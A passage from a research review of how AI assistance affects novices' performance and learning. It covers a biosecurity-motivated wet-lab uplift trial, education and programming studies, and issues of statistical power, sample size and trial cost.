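| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |
| Failed after a wrong choice | 4 | 31 |
| Failed after a workable choice | 44 | 17 |

The number of successes is the same in both columns, but the explanation for the failures differs. Under the original coding, 44 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed appeared to have done so because of poor bench work. After recoding, 31 of the 48 were using a combination or method that could not have worked, however skilled they were.

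Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate at the hands-on stage "could be as high as 41%". The 31 people who chose wrongly never had a fair chance at the physical work, so nobody knows how they would have done. If people who choose well also tend to work carefully, the 29 who chose correctly were probably better than average at the bench, and 41% is too high for novices in general. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for 12 successes out of 29 is wide, from about 26% to 59%.

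Recoding by the last attempt could also exaggerate the role of wrong choices. Because participants could repeat the task, someone might have started with the right materials, failed because of a mistake in technique, blamed the materials and switched to the wrong ones. The new coding would count that person as having chosen wrongly, although poor technique caused the first failure. Beginners can find it hard to tell the two kinds of failure apart, which is one reason they abandon good advice.

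The conversations show that the models often gave incorrect advice about this step, partly because the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts badly. Much of the help had failed before anyone picked up equipment. The recoded figures cover only the AI arm, so they can't show whether its members chose better or worse than they would have with the internet alone.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

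The trial's evidence about bench skill matters to a longer dispute. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentoring, not reading, and that delicate work depends on muscle memory and a feel for what one sees and touches. If the lack of this skill is the main obstacle, most beginners would fail even with perfect written instructions from a model. The trial's results, as first coded, fitted this view well.

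Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak take the opposite view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026). They and their colleagues at SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They point out that "tacit knowledge" can refer to any know-how an experiment needs, including basic skills, and warn that biosecurity professionals may be relying too heavily on beginners' inexperience as a safeguard. Mak is also an author of the reanalysis, so the two pieces are not independent.

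The reanalysis weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation without ruling it out. Of the 29 people who made a workable choice, 17 still failed, so the physical work was difficult. But a low completion rate does not imply a lack of manual skill, because at least on this task, a large share of the failures began with a wrong decision at the computer.

The AI arm did slightly worse at cloning and had its clearest advantage in cell culture, where people have to judge the state of living cells and treat them gently. This pattern also fits poorly with the simplest version of the tacit-knowledge explanation. If models helped with facts but not with handling, they should have helped most with cloning, which depended on a decision that needed no handling. Active Site interprets its results as signs of modest help with tasks that involve tacit knowledge. A person can describe what they see and get a suggestion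 about what to change, which may replace some of what a mentor would do. With so few successes in most tasks, though, chance could also have produced this pattern.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues retested the choice of materials and method with models from 2026 and found that they avoided several of the 2025 models' serious mistakes. The newer models were also much more robust to low-quality prompts, which matters at least as much because novices are most likely to write them.

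If all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI arm, compared with 18% of the control arm, so AI users would have done much better at cloning, the one task on which they actually did worse. This rough estimate is close to a best case, because it assumes that everyone would have followed the correct advice and that those who chose wrongly were as good at lab work as those who chose well.

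The retest also tested only the models' answers, and no new novices carried them out. It shows that the answers have improved. Treating it as a measurement of uplift in 2026 would assume that a model's score on its own predicts how well people perform with its help, an assumption that failed in the medical study. But the retest is a good reason not to cite the 2025 trial as evidence that current models can't help novices in the laboratory.

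### Learning when to trust the answer

People might get better at judging a model's answers if they could find out which ones were right. Most studies give them no chance to learn this way. In the medical study, each person dealt with at most two scenarios. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the staff who collected the data did not have the answers to most of the tests. This protected the study from bias, but it also meant the staff could not have told participants how they were doing.

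This is common in research on people working with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 74 studies, found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. This measure, called synergy, is a much harder test than uplift. If a novice scores 10% alone and 30% with AI, and the AI scores 50% alone, the uplift is 20 percentage points but the synergy is minus 20. The meta-analysis found negative synergy where the AI was better than the people and positive synergy where the people were better than the AI.

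Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies to see what chance participants had to learn. In the typical study, people attended one session with no practice, made about 30 decisions and never found out whether any of them was correct. Only ten of the studies included conditions with feedback on results. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the work, announced it in October 2026 in *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, calling the earlier verdict too pessimistic.

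The reanalysis expresses synergy as an effect size, g, where zero means that people with AI matched the better of the two alone.

| Conditions | Average synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without feedback, people who got explanations from an AI system did clearly worse than either the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can also learn how reliable the AI is. Chatbots give long explanations, and to a beginner a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may look much like an explanation of a right one.

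The evidence for a benefit from feedback is thin. Both intervals for conditions with feedback include zero, and the result for explanations and feedback together comes from only 24 of the 370 effect sizes. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked the other characteristics considered in the original meta-analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

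Most of the 74 studies also asked people to make many short, similar decisions, where feedback can be immediate. In a long laboratory procedure, feedback may arrive days after the mistake, and a failed experiment doesn't show whether the advice or the technique was at fault. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. In three studies with detailed enough records, they found that participants learned over successive decisions to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

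## Performance without the AI and on new tasks

People can learn when to trust a model without learning the task itself. For example, someone can become very good at getting working code out of a chatbot and still be unable to write any alone. Education researchers separate the two kinds of learning by varying the test. They can test students on the practised task with the help, on the same kind of task without it, or on a different task.

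A transfer test uses a different task from the one practised. Transfer can be near or far, with no exact boundary between the two. For a student who has practised the roller coaster problem with a tutor, finding the speed of a skier at the bottom of a frictionless slope is near transfer, because the story is new but the same six lines solve it. Finding the speed of an electron after a voltage has accelerated it is far transfer. Energy is still conserved, but the problem doesn't involve height or gravity, so the student has to notice that the old idea applies.

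### Tests that fit the lessons

Tutoring researchers usually remove the tutor before the final test, so VanLehn's effect sizes mostly describe independent performance. But the tests vary a good deal in how closely they follow what the tutor taught. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) combined 50 studies that compared tutoring programs with conventional teaching. The median effect was 0.66 standard deviations, but the effect depended heavily on whether a study used a local test, which suited what the course taught, or a standardised commercial, district, state or national test.

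| Type of test | Number of studies | Average effect size | Percentile among conventionally taught students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 38 | 0.73 | 77th |
| Both | 3 | 0.45 | 67th |
| Standardised | 9 | 0.13 | 55th |

Kulik and Fletcher excluded studies whose tests reused questions from the lessons, so the gap is not simply due to students seeing the same questions twice.

The studies with standardised tests also tended to be larger, and many of them evaluated Cognitive Tutor, a widely used program for school mathematics. Studies that used both kinds of test are therefore better evidence of whether the type of test matters. In a 1997 study of an early version of Cognitive Tutor, the effect was 0.99 on local tests and 0.36 on standardised ones. In a later study of seventh-grade pupils, the effects were 0.71 and 0.18. The type of test seems to matter even when the program and the pupils are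 the same.

One reason is that the local tests required pupils to solve problems, as Cognitive Tutor had taught them to do, while the standardised tests were multiple-choice and relied more on recognising the right answer. The small effect on standardised tests may therefore be partly due to a poor match between test and program. Even so, for a school that wants its pupils to get better at mathematics in general, the 0.13 on standardised tests is more relevant than the 0.73 on local tests.

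A test that fits the course can still be demanding. The two largest effects in the review, 1.97 and 3.18, came from evaluations of a program that trained US Navy computer technicians. In the evaluation with the larger effect, 12 people spent 16 weeks with the program and easily outscored 12 others who had taken a 35-week classroom course. Their tests included an oral examination and troubleshooting in teams of three, in response to real requests for technical help. The sample was tiny, but these tests were much closer to the job than most school tests are.

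### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

Designers built the programs in the tutoring studies to teach, whereas a general chatbot will also do a student's work. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a trial of what happens when students practise with a general chatbot and then lose it. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes in the ninth to eleventh grades took part in four 90-minute sessions, on topics that made up about 15% of the term's mathematics.

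The control group practised with textbooks and class notes. Another group had GPT Base, a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 much like ordinary ChatGPT. The remaining students had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with safeguards. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, GPT Tutor included input from teachers and gave students hints instead of answers. After practising, students took an exam without either chatbot.

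During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, which never had AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this gap.

These percentages are relative to the control group's scores. If the control group had averaged 40 out of 100 both times, GPT Base students would have averaged about 59 in practice and 33 on the exam, and GPT Tutor students about 91 in practice and near 40 on the exam. Ranked by practice scores alone, GPT Tutor would come first, GPT Base second and textbooks last. On the exam, students who had used textbooks did about as well as those who had used GPT Tutor and better than those who had used GPT Base.

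Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Another possible explanation is that the control group had practised under exam conditions, while the others had to adjust to working without a tool. But the GPT Tutor students also lost their tool and did about as well as the control group, so the change of conditions probably explains little of the 17% gap.

GPT Tutor both withheld answers and drew on teachers' knowledge of the problems, so it is less clear which of these protected its users. Later studies cast doubt on withholding answers as the explanation. In their November 2026 review for the AI Hub for Education at Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe an experiment with 199 American college students. Students who immediately got the right answer and an explanation did better on the final test than those whose chatbot began with encouragement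 and hints. In another experiment, with 241 German pupils, adding prompts about motivation or study strategies to a chatbot did not improve learning. The teachers' input may therefore have mattered more than the hints, though these studies also differed in age group and subject.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Adults at work may have more reason than schoolchildren to understand what a chatbot gives them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Most had at least four years' coding experience, so they were novices only at Trio.

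Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution to either task. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

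The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on average, with an effect size of 0.74. That is about 15% of the available marks, although the paper gives the gap as 17%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either. Everyone in it finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. But some AI users spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them on their own, which was probably useful practice. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

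| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
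| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The table is weak evidence about how best to use a chatbot, because the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked follow-up questions may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with.

The quiz also tested only part of independent performance. It covered concepts, reading code and finding errors, but participants did not have to write a Trio program unaided, because the researchers did not want small syntax errors to affect the scores. The researchers paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, which gave the AI users little reason to stop and learn. An engineer who expected to use Trio for years might behave differently.

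#### Does the gap last?

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the tasks. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, a September 2026 study of 55 people, also included a later test. The group without AI scored higher on its retention quiz both times. Immediately after the session, 85% of the group without AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 48% of the AI group. Between the two tests, the share who could recall nothing stayed at 4% without AI but rose from 24% to 41% with it. However, people remember less of what they did not write, and a programmer can understand a solution without remembering any line of it.

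At least one study of programmers found no loss in performance without the AI. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners training with an AI code generator wrote code that was 1.8 times as correct as the comparison group's, in much less time. Without the generator, they then did about as well as the comparison group, and slightly better a week later, though that difference was not statistically significant. They may have kept up because their training also had them regularly modify code by hand, after the tasks on which they could use AI.

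Researchers also have to make sure that people work alone, because otherwise a test of independent performance can end up measuring assisted performance. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did, and some participants also used AI on the quiz. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

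### A university tutor that few students used

Course grades are harder to interpret than a quiz at the end of an experiment, though they may seem more realistic. An example is the University of Maryland trial in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned half of 30 instructors to add a GPT-4o study assistant to their course websites in autumn 2025. The assistant drew on course materials that the instructors selected. Access to it lowered grades by 0.37 standard deviations and reduced online participation among sections of the same course.

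The loss was smaller and less certain across all the courses, including those the researchers could match only with similar courses. Liu and colleagues first estimated it at 0.27 standard deviations. A newer version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports 0.29, which is still not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The estimated effects on homework scores were zero or negative, so students didn't get the short-term boost that Bastani and colleagues saw in practice sessions.

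Bartanen, an education professor, objects that few students used the assistant. Only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those who did had just one session. Most of the use came from one or two courses. The assistant could guide students towards an answer, but by default it gave the answer directly, and only two instructors had the guiding mode switched on at the end of the term. He thinks a tool that so few people used should have had almost no effect, and that it hardly counted as tutoring.

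The complier calculation makes his point more precise. If the whole loss of 0.37 standard deviations came from the 15% of students in the matched sections who used the assistant, those students would have lost an average of about 2.5 standard deviations each (0.37 ÷ 0.15). That would move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. A study assistant is unlikely to have so large an effect, especially when many of its users opened it only once.

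Therefore, either access affected students who never used the assistant, or something else caused the difference. Liu and colleagues found that users were more likely than non-users to say they had asked their instructors fewer questions, but this doesn't explain the losses among non-users. Chance differences between instructors are a more likely explanation. The trial had thousands of students but randomly assigned only 30 instructors, who may have graded differently and set different amounts of online work. Kulik and Fletcher similarly excluded school grades from their review because teachers award them on different bases.

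The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning. Course grades are also an imperfect measure of independent performance, because they can include homework, and students in both groups could probably use other chatbots for homework.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study led by Liu, this time of younger pupils, that had the opposite result. About 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona had access to Goblins, a mathematics website whose AI tutor gives step-by-step help by text, on a virtual whiteboard or in conversation. Teachers chose the problems. Pupils who solved more than 50 problems over the year scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a standardised test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

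That is close to Kulik and Fletcher's average of 0.13 for standardised tests, and half the pupils practised this much, an unusually high share for educational software. But the study did not randomly assign pupils to use Goblins, and as Barshay points out, those who practised more may have been more motivated. The Maryland study compared students with and without access, whereas the Arizona study compared frequent users with everyone else, so both results can be accurate. Neither study shows what effect an hour of AI tutoring has on a typical pupil.

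### When AI helps people learn

The 52 studies in the Stanford review have conflicting results, and Walker and colleagues think this may be partly because students use AI in different ways. They distinguish between using AI to produce work, such as an essay or a homework answer, and using it to understand new material. Producing work with AI can lower students' later performance without it, while using AI to study has better but still mixed results.

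*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two sets of results showing opposite effects on unaided performance. In trials with 1,222 participants in total, AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, with the harm concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In a supervised trial with 211 American undergraduates, access to an AI assistant while learning an unfamiliar technical topic raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, and it was larger among students who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

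In both cases, participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison between asking for explanations and asking for answers has the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's table. One study in the review avoids this by changing the rules of practice. American middle-school pupils using an AI tutor on a mathematics platform improved significantly on the practised material only if they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Even then, they showed no significant overall improvement on a delayed test.

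The gains from AI assistance also did not last in two smaller comparisons. Programmers who used the AI assistant GitHub Copilot did better at the time, but not when they repeated the tasks without it about a week later. University students who received feedback that teaching assistants had written with AI suggestions revised their work better, but did not do significantly better on a later test. But 58 American high-school students who learned neuroscience with an interactive AI textbook did better than students who used an ordinary digital textbook, both immediately and three to seven days later.

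There is much less evidence on transfer and lasting skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment with 117 participants in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to knowledge or transfer. Walker and colleagues found gains that lasted up to a week but no evidence on whether gains last longer. They call for more studies that test people after AI access ends and on tasks other than the one they practised.

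### What uplift trials have tested

Uplift researchers have mostly measured how well people perform with AI assistance. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the treatment arm had access to its models throughout. Many participants may have learned lasting skills during their weeks at the bench, but the success rates don't separate those skills from the help participants were still getting. The researchers simulated the trial's estimate for a new task from the results of the existing five, without testing participants on another procedure.

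The order of conditions matters too. In Amazon's planning study, the crossover group worked without the model on the first day and with it on the second. Testing what people had learned from the model would require the opposite order and a comparison group that worked without it on both days. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the ten participants who alternated between working with and without AI answered some questions unaided after using it on others, but the researchers used those answers as a comparison for the AI-assisted ones, not to test learning.

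Some trials of AI assistance outside biosecurity have gone further. Wiles and colleagues retested their consultants without ChatGPT, and Kumar and colleagues tested their doctors on a different make of ultrasound device from the one they had practised with. The test on a different device measured near transfer, because the doctors still had to record views of the heart.

The published success rates from the 2025 laboratory trial do not show what participants could do once they no longer had the models. They also do not show whether working through one procedure with AI had prepared participants for another, which a transfer test would measure. The laboratory tasks were all new in the sense that the participants were novices who had never practised them.

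### Which question each test answers

Whether people still have the AI and whether the task is new are separate choices, so there are four possible tests.

| | With the AI | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Practised task | Can people do this task as long as they have the tool? | Have they learned to do it themselves? |
| New task | Can people with the tool do other tasks too? | Does what they learned carry over? |

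Assisted performance is the right measure when people will keep the AI. A nurse whose ultrasound device includes guidance software can use it with every patient, so how well the nurse scans without it matters little. The same is true of someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, because the developer can't take it back. Tests without AI could be badly misleading in such cases. The Turkish students who had used GPT Base did 48% better than the control group when they had the chatbot and 17% worse when they didn't, but a person with permanent access would always have it.

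How well people perform without the AI matters when they may lose access to it, for example because a company closes their account, or when they work somewhere without a connection. It is also the only fair test of whether they have acquired a skill. A firm that says its AI assistant trains junior programmers needs to show what they can do without it. If the firm also says the training prepares them for other work, it needs a transfer test as well.

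The two kinds of performance can also depend on each other. Shen and Tamkin tested whether programmers could read code and find errors because people need those skills to check AI-written code. Someone who never learns them may do well with a model that is nearly always right, but fail on the one step it gets wrong. Many of the novices who used wrong materials in the laboratory trial may have known too little to spot the models' bad advice.

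## Participants, sample size and changing models

What people know before a study begins affects how well they do both with and without AI, and researchers set different limits on that knowledge. Of the four studies below, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) set the strictest limit on laboratory experience. It was a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants to describe their own backgrounds.

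| Study | Limit on experience | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | At most two weeks of hands-on work in the main techniques | 153 people from the Boston area, 81% of them undergraduates |
| Computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments | 10 people from non-scientific fields and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds |
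| Los Alamos pilot (Romero-Severson and colleagues) | No wet-lab experience | 10 employees of the laboratory |
| Amazon's planning study | In three of four domains, at least one relevant college course but no degree | 527 people recruited from more than 2,000 who registered |

Half the participants in the laboratory trial came from biological fields, although 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience. A biology student may know the vocabulary of a procedure without having done it. Knowing the vocabulary helps with both searching the web and questioning a chatbot, so prior schooling can raise the results of both arms and could widen or narrow the gap between them. A result from these students may not hold for people who left school at 16, or for chemists.

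Hong and colleagues checked whether AI's effect on cell culture depended on participants' biology experience, their experience with language models or their score on a non-verbal reasoning test, and found no clear evidence that it did. The link between higher reasoning scores and better odds of success was almost the same size in the control arm (odds ratio 1.95, P = 0.020) and the AI arm (odds ratio 1.84, P = 0.075), and a direct test of the difference gave P = 0.90. The fact that the link was significant only in the control arm is therefore not evidence that AI made up for weaker reasoning.

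The trial could also have missed real differences between types of participant. Gipiškis and colleagues say in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that testing whether an effect varies between groups takes about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself. They also advise researchers to record people's backgrounds before random assignment, but Hong and colleagues ran their baseline surveys at the fifth session, after several days of work with or without AI. Those days probably didn't change what people reported about their schooling, but they could have changed how they rated their own experience with chatbots.

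### Pay and persistence

Researchers who study deliberate harm can't recruit the people they are worried about, so they use students or professionals. Paskov and colleagues note that these stand-ins have different motives and constraints. Pay is one of the few ways researchers can influence how hard participants try. Participants in the laboratory trial earned an hourly rate, plus a bonus for completing the protocol. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no reward for good answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but also little to persist with a hard question.

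Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that paying participants could imitate a malicious person's motivation but could also attract people who mainly want the money. The timetable also limited who could join the laboratory trial, because participants had to be free for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks of the summer. They attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, but people can attend reliably without being determined to finish, and the trial can't show what more driven people would have done with the same models.

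### Skill with the AI

An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner at using generative AI would probably show little uplift, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Trials with untrained and practised users therefore measure different things. Researchers can report participants' skill with AI, teach it or select for it, but their choice will affect the result.

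Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training, and the AI arm then averaged 23 prompts a day. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Four in ten people never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). The UK AI Security Institute found that heavier users did better, and the interval is wide enough to be consistent with that. Heavy use can also be a sign of difficulty, because people who are stuck ask more questions.

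Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach some bench skills better than text, and that more training in using AI might have produced better results.

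Gipiškis and colleagues recommend measuring participants' skill with AI before assignment and then randomising separately within each skill level, so that neither arm gets more of the experienced users by chance. Hong and colleagues randomised separately only within morning and afternoon sessions, to ensure enough laboratory space.

### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. It depends on the number of participants, the size of the effect and the base rate. Researchers have to guess the effect size and base rate before they start. In the laboratory trial, these guesses were good for cell culture but poor for the other two core tasks.

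| Task | Without AI: assumed | Without AI: actual | With AI: assumed | With AI: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

If success at each task were independent, the assumed rate for completing all three without AI would be 0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42, or 13%. The planners expected success at cell culture and success at virus production to have a correlation of 0.40, which raises the chance of managing both from 22% to 32%. Multiplying by 0.585 for cloning gives 18.8% for all three. They needed about 75 people in each arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, and recruited 76 and 77.

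Experts did not guess much better. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results, and Parry and colleagues report that the median forecast for the control arm was 12%. Knowing the science did not guarantee an accurate forecast. The median virologist expected 30% without AI and 40% with it, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

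Hong and colleagues calculate that, with a control rate of 6.6%, their trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. So if AI had doubled the odds, a trial of this size would have missed the effect almost two times in three. The planners' assumptions implied an odds ratio of about 2.9. The trial had as many participants as planned, but it lost much of its power because so few of them finished.

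These power figures are rough, because the 6.6% comes from only five people. The true control rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, and the power would differ across that range. A larger pilot would have given the planners a better starting estimate. For future trials, Hong and colleagues recommend either a larger pilot or a longer trial, so that people have more time to finish.

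### What a non-significant result leaves open

A non-significant result can still be compatible with a large benefit from AI, and the confidence interval shows how large. For the main outcome of the laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Calculated from the published counts, the interval in percentage points ran from a 10-point drop in the completion rate to a 7-point rise. That rules out the improvement of nearly 22 points that the planners had hoped to detect, and the 15-point gap between the forecasters' two median predictions. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit for these novices with these models, but it is not evidence that AI had no effect, because a rise from 6.6% to 12% is also consistent with the data.

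To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers can use an equivalence test. They decide beforehand the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check whether the whole interval fits inside that limit. If the limit were 3 percentage points in either direction, the trial's interval would be far too wide. Even if 6.6% of participants finished in each arm, the 95% interval would fit only with more than 500 people per arm.

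### Rich description or a strict test

Romero-Severson and colleagues think that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance. In their pilot, five people had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and five had only the internet. Everyone attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria, and experts helped those who got stuck. Three people with AI and one without it completed all three days on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with AI and three without. Laboratory instruments then confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without.

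The observations were more informative than the totals because they showed problems that a completion rate would have missed. Five of the six failures on the first attempt came on the second day, which shows where beginners had trouble. In earlier tryouts with a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech, volunteers kept getting instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The model in the final pilot gave better instructions, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down.

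Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that aptitude, temperament and motivation vary too much between people for a formal test to work well, and that success is hard to measure. They also say that regulators and designers don't yet face a "go or no-go" decision that needs a single answer. Knowing how AI changes a beginner's behaviour can suggest where to put a safeguard, which a significant difference alone can't do. They would rather researchers recorded the number and type of mistakes at each stage of a procedure.

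Variation between people is a weak argument against formal tests, because researchers use random assignment and statistical tests to deal with it. It is a better argument for larger samples. Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer larger studies, but their rule for choosing the size is hard to defend. They suggest dividing 1 by the probability that a would-be attacker stops using the AI after a failure, so a 1% chance of stopping calls for about 100 participants in the group with AI. They say this would detect successes that happen about 1% of the time, but the chance that someone stops using the AI differs from the chance that the AI enables them to succeed. Even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would contain no successes more than a third of the time.

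Their advice on choosing tasks is stronger. They want procedures that almost nobody can finish without AI, because a study can't detect much uplift if most of the control arm succeeds anyway. Suppose nine of 77 people with AI finish a task. If none of the 76 controls finish, that is strong evidence of a benefit (P = 0.002 in a one-sided test). If five controls finish, the same nine successes could easily be due to chance. But a task that is too hard for the control arm may also be too hard for people with AI.

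#### The case for a stricter threshold

Gipiškis and colleagues take almost the opposite approach to statistics. Their 33 guidelines cover every stage of a study, from writing down hypotheses to sharing data. For new claims about the effects of AI, they recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05. They argue that early studies set precedents, that researchers in a young field have many choices in their analysis, and that false findings could influence important decisions about releasing AI systems. They would relax the threshold for direct replications and for pre-registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

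They recommend reporting exact P-values with effect sizes and intervals, and describing evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong", rather than treating 0.005 as another pass mark. This would avoid some of the confusion over the laboratory trial's cell culture result, where the P-value was above or below 0.05 depending on who was included in the analysis.

The stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but makes a study of the same size more likely to miss a real effect. At 0.005, the laboratory trial's power to detect a doubling of the odds would have fallen from 36% to below 10%. The stricter threshold is therefore a poor choice for testing whether a model is dangerous, particularly if readers take "not significant" to mean "safe". It makes more sense for testing a company's claim that its product makes workers more productive. For hazardous tasks, the upper end of the interval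 is more useful than either threshold because it shows how large a benefit the study has failed to rule out.

The Los Alamos pilot was too small to meet the standard. With five people in each group, even five successes against none would give a two-sided P-value of 0.008. Most other studies would also have difficulty meeting it. Gipiškis and colleagues suggest planning for an effect size of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no better estimate. With their threshold and 90% power, that requires roughly 210 to 370 people in each group. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total.

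#### What large trials cost

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to Righetti's essay for METR. It would have needed about 440 people in each arm to have 90% power to detect a doubling of the odds from a control rate of 6.6% at the usual significance threshold, or about 765 at a threshold of 0.005. If costs rose in proportion to the number of people, trials of those sizes would cost about $11 million and $19 million. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the real figures would probably be lower, but each extra participant would still need paid hours and a place at a bench.

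Righetti thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled people to run trials, especially people good at operations. By his estimates, two leading sets of biology test questions cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to produce, so a trial is not unusually expensive by the field's standards. Gipiškis and colleagues accept that their guidelines will be demanding for some teams, and that nobody has tested whether following them makes studies better.

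The two positions overlap in practice. Gipiškis and colleagues ask researchers to collect chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain their results. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a few large studies, possibly run by a consortium, to find out where AI helps, followed by cheaper tests of those points on each new model. The laboratory trial supports combining the two approaches. Its main comparison was too imprecise to support firm conclusions, but Rodriguez and colleagues used its conversations and notebooks to trace many failures to incorrect advice from the models. A small descriptive study can also find such problems at much lower cost, but it can't show how common they are or put a useful upper limit on how much AI helps.

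### When the model changes during the study

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviews are a good source for problems that published papers leave out, because three of the 16 studies discussed were unlikely ever to be published due to security or commercial concerns. They provide little information about how developers run their own trials, since only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

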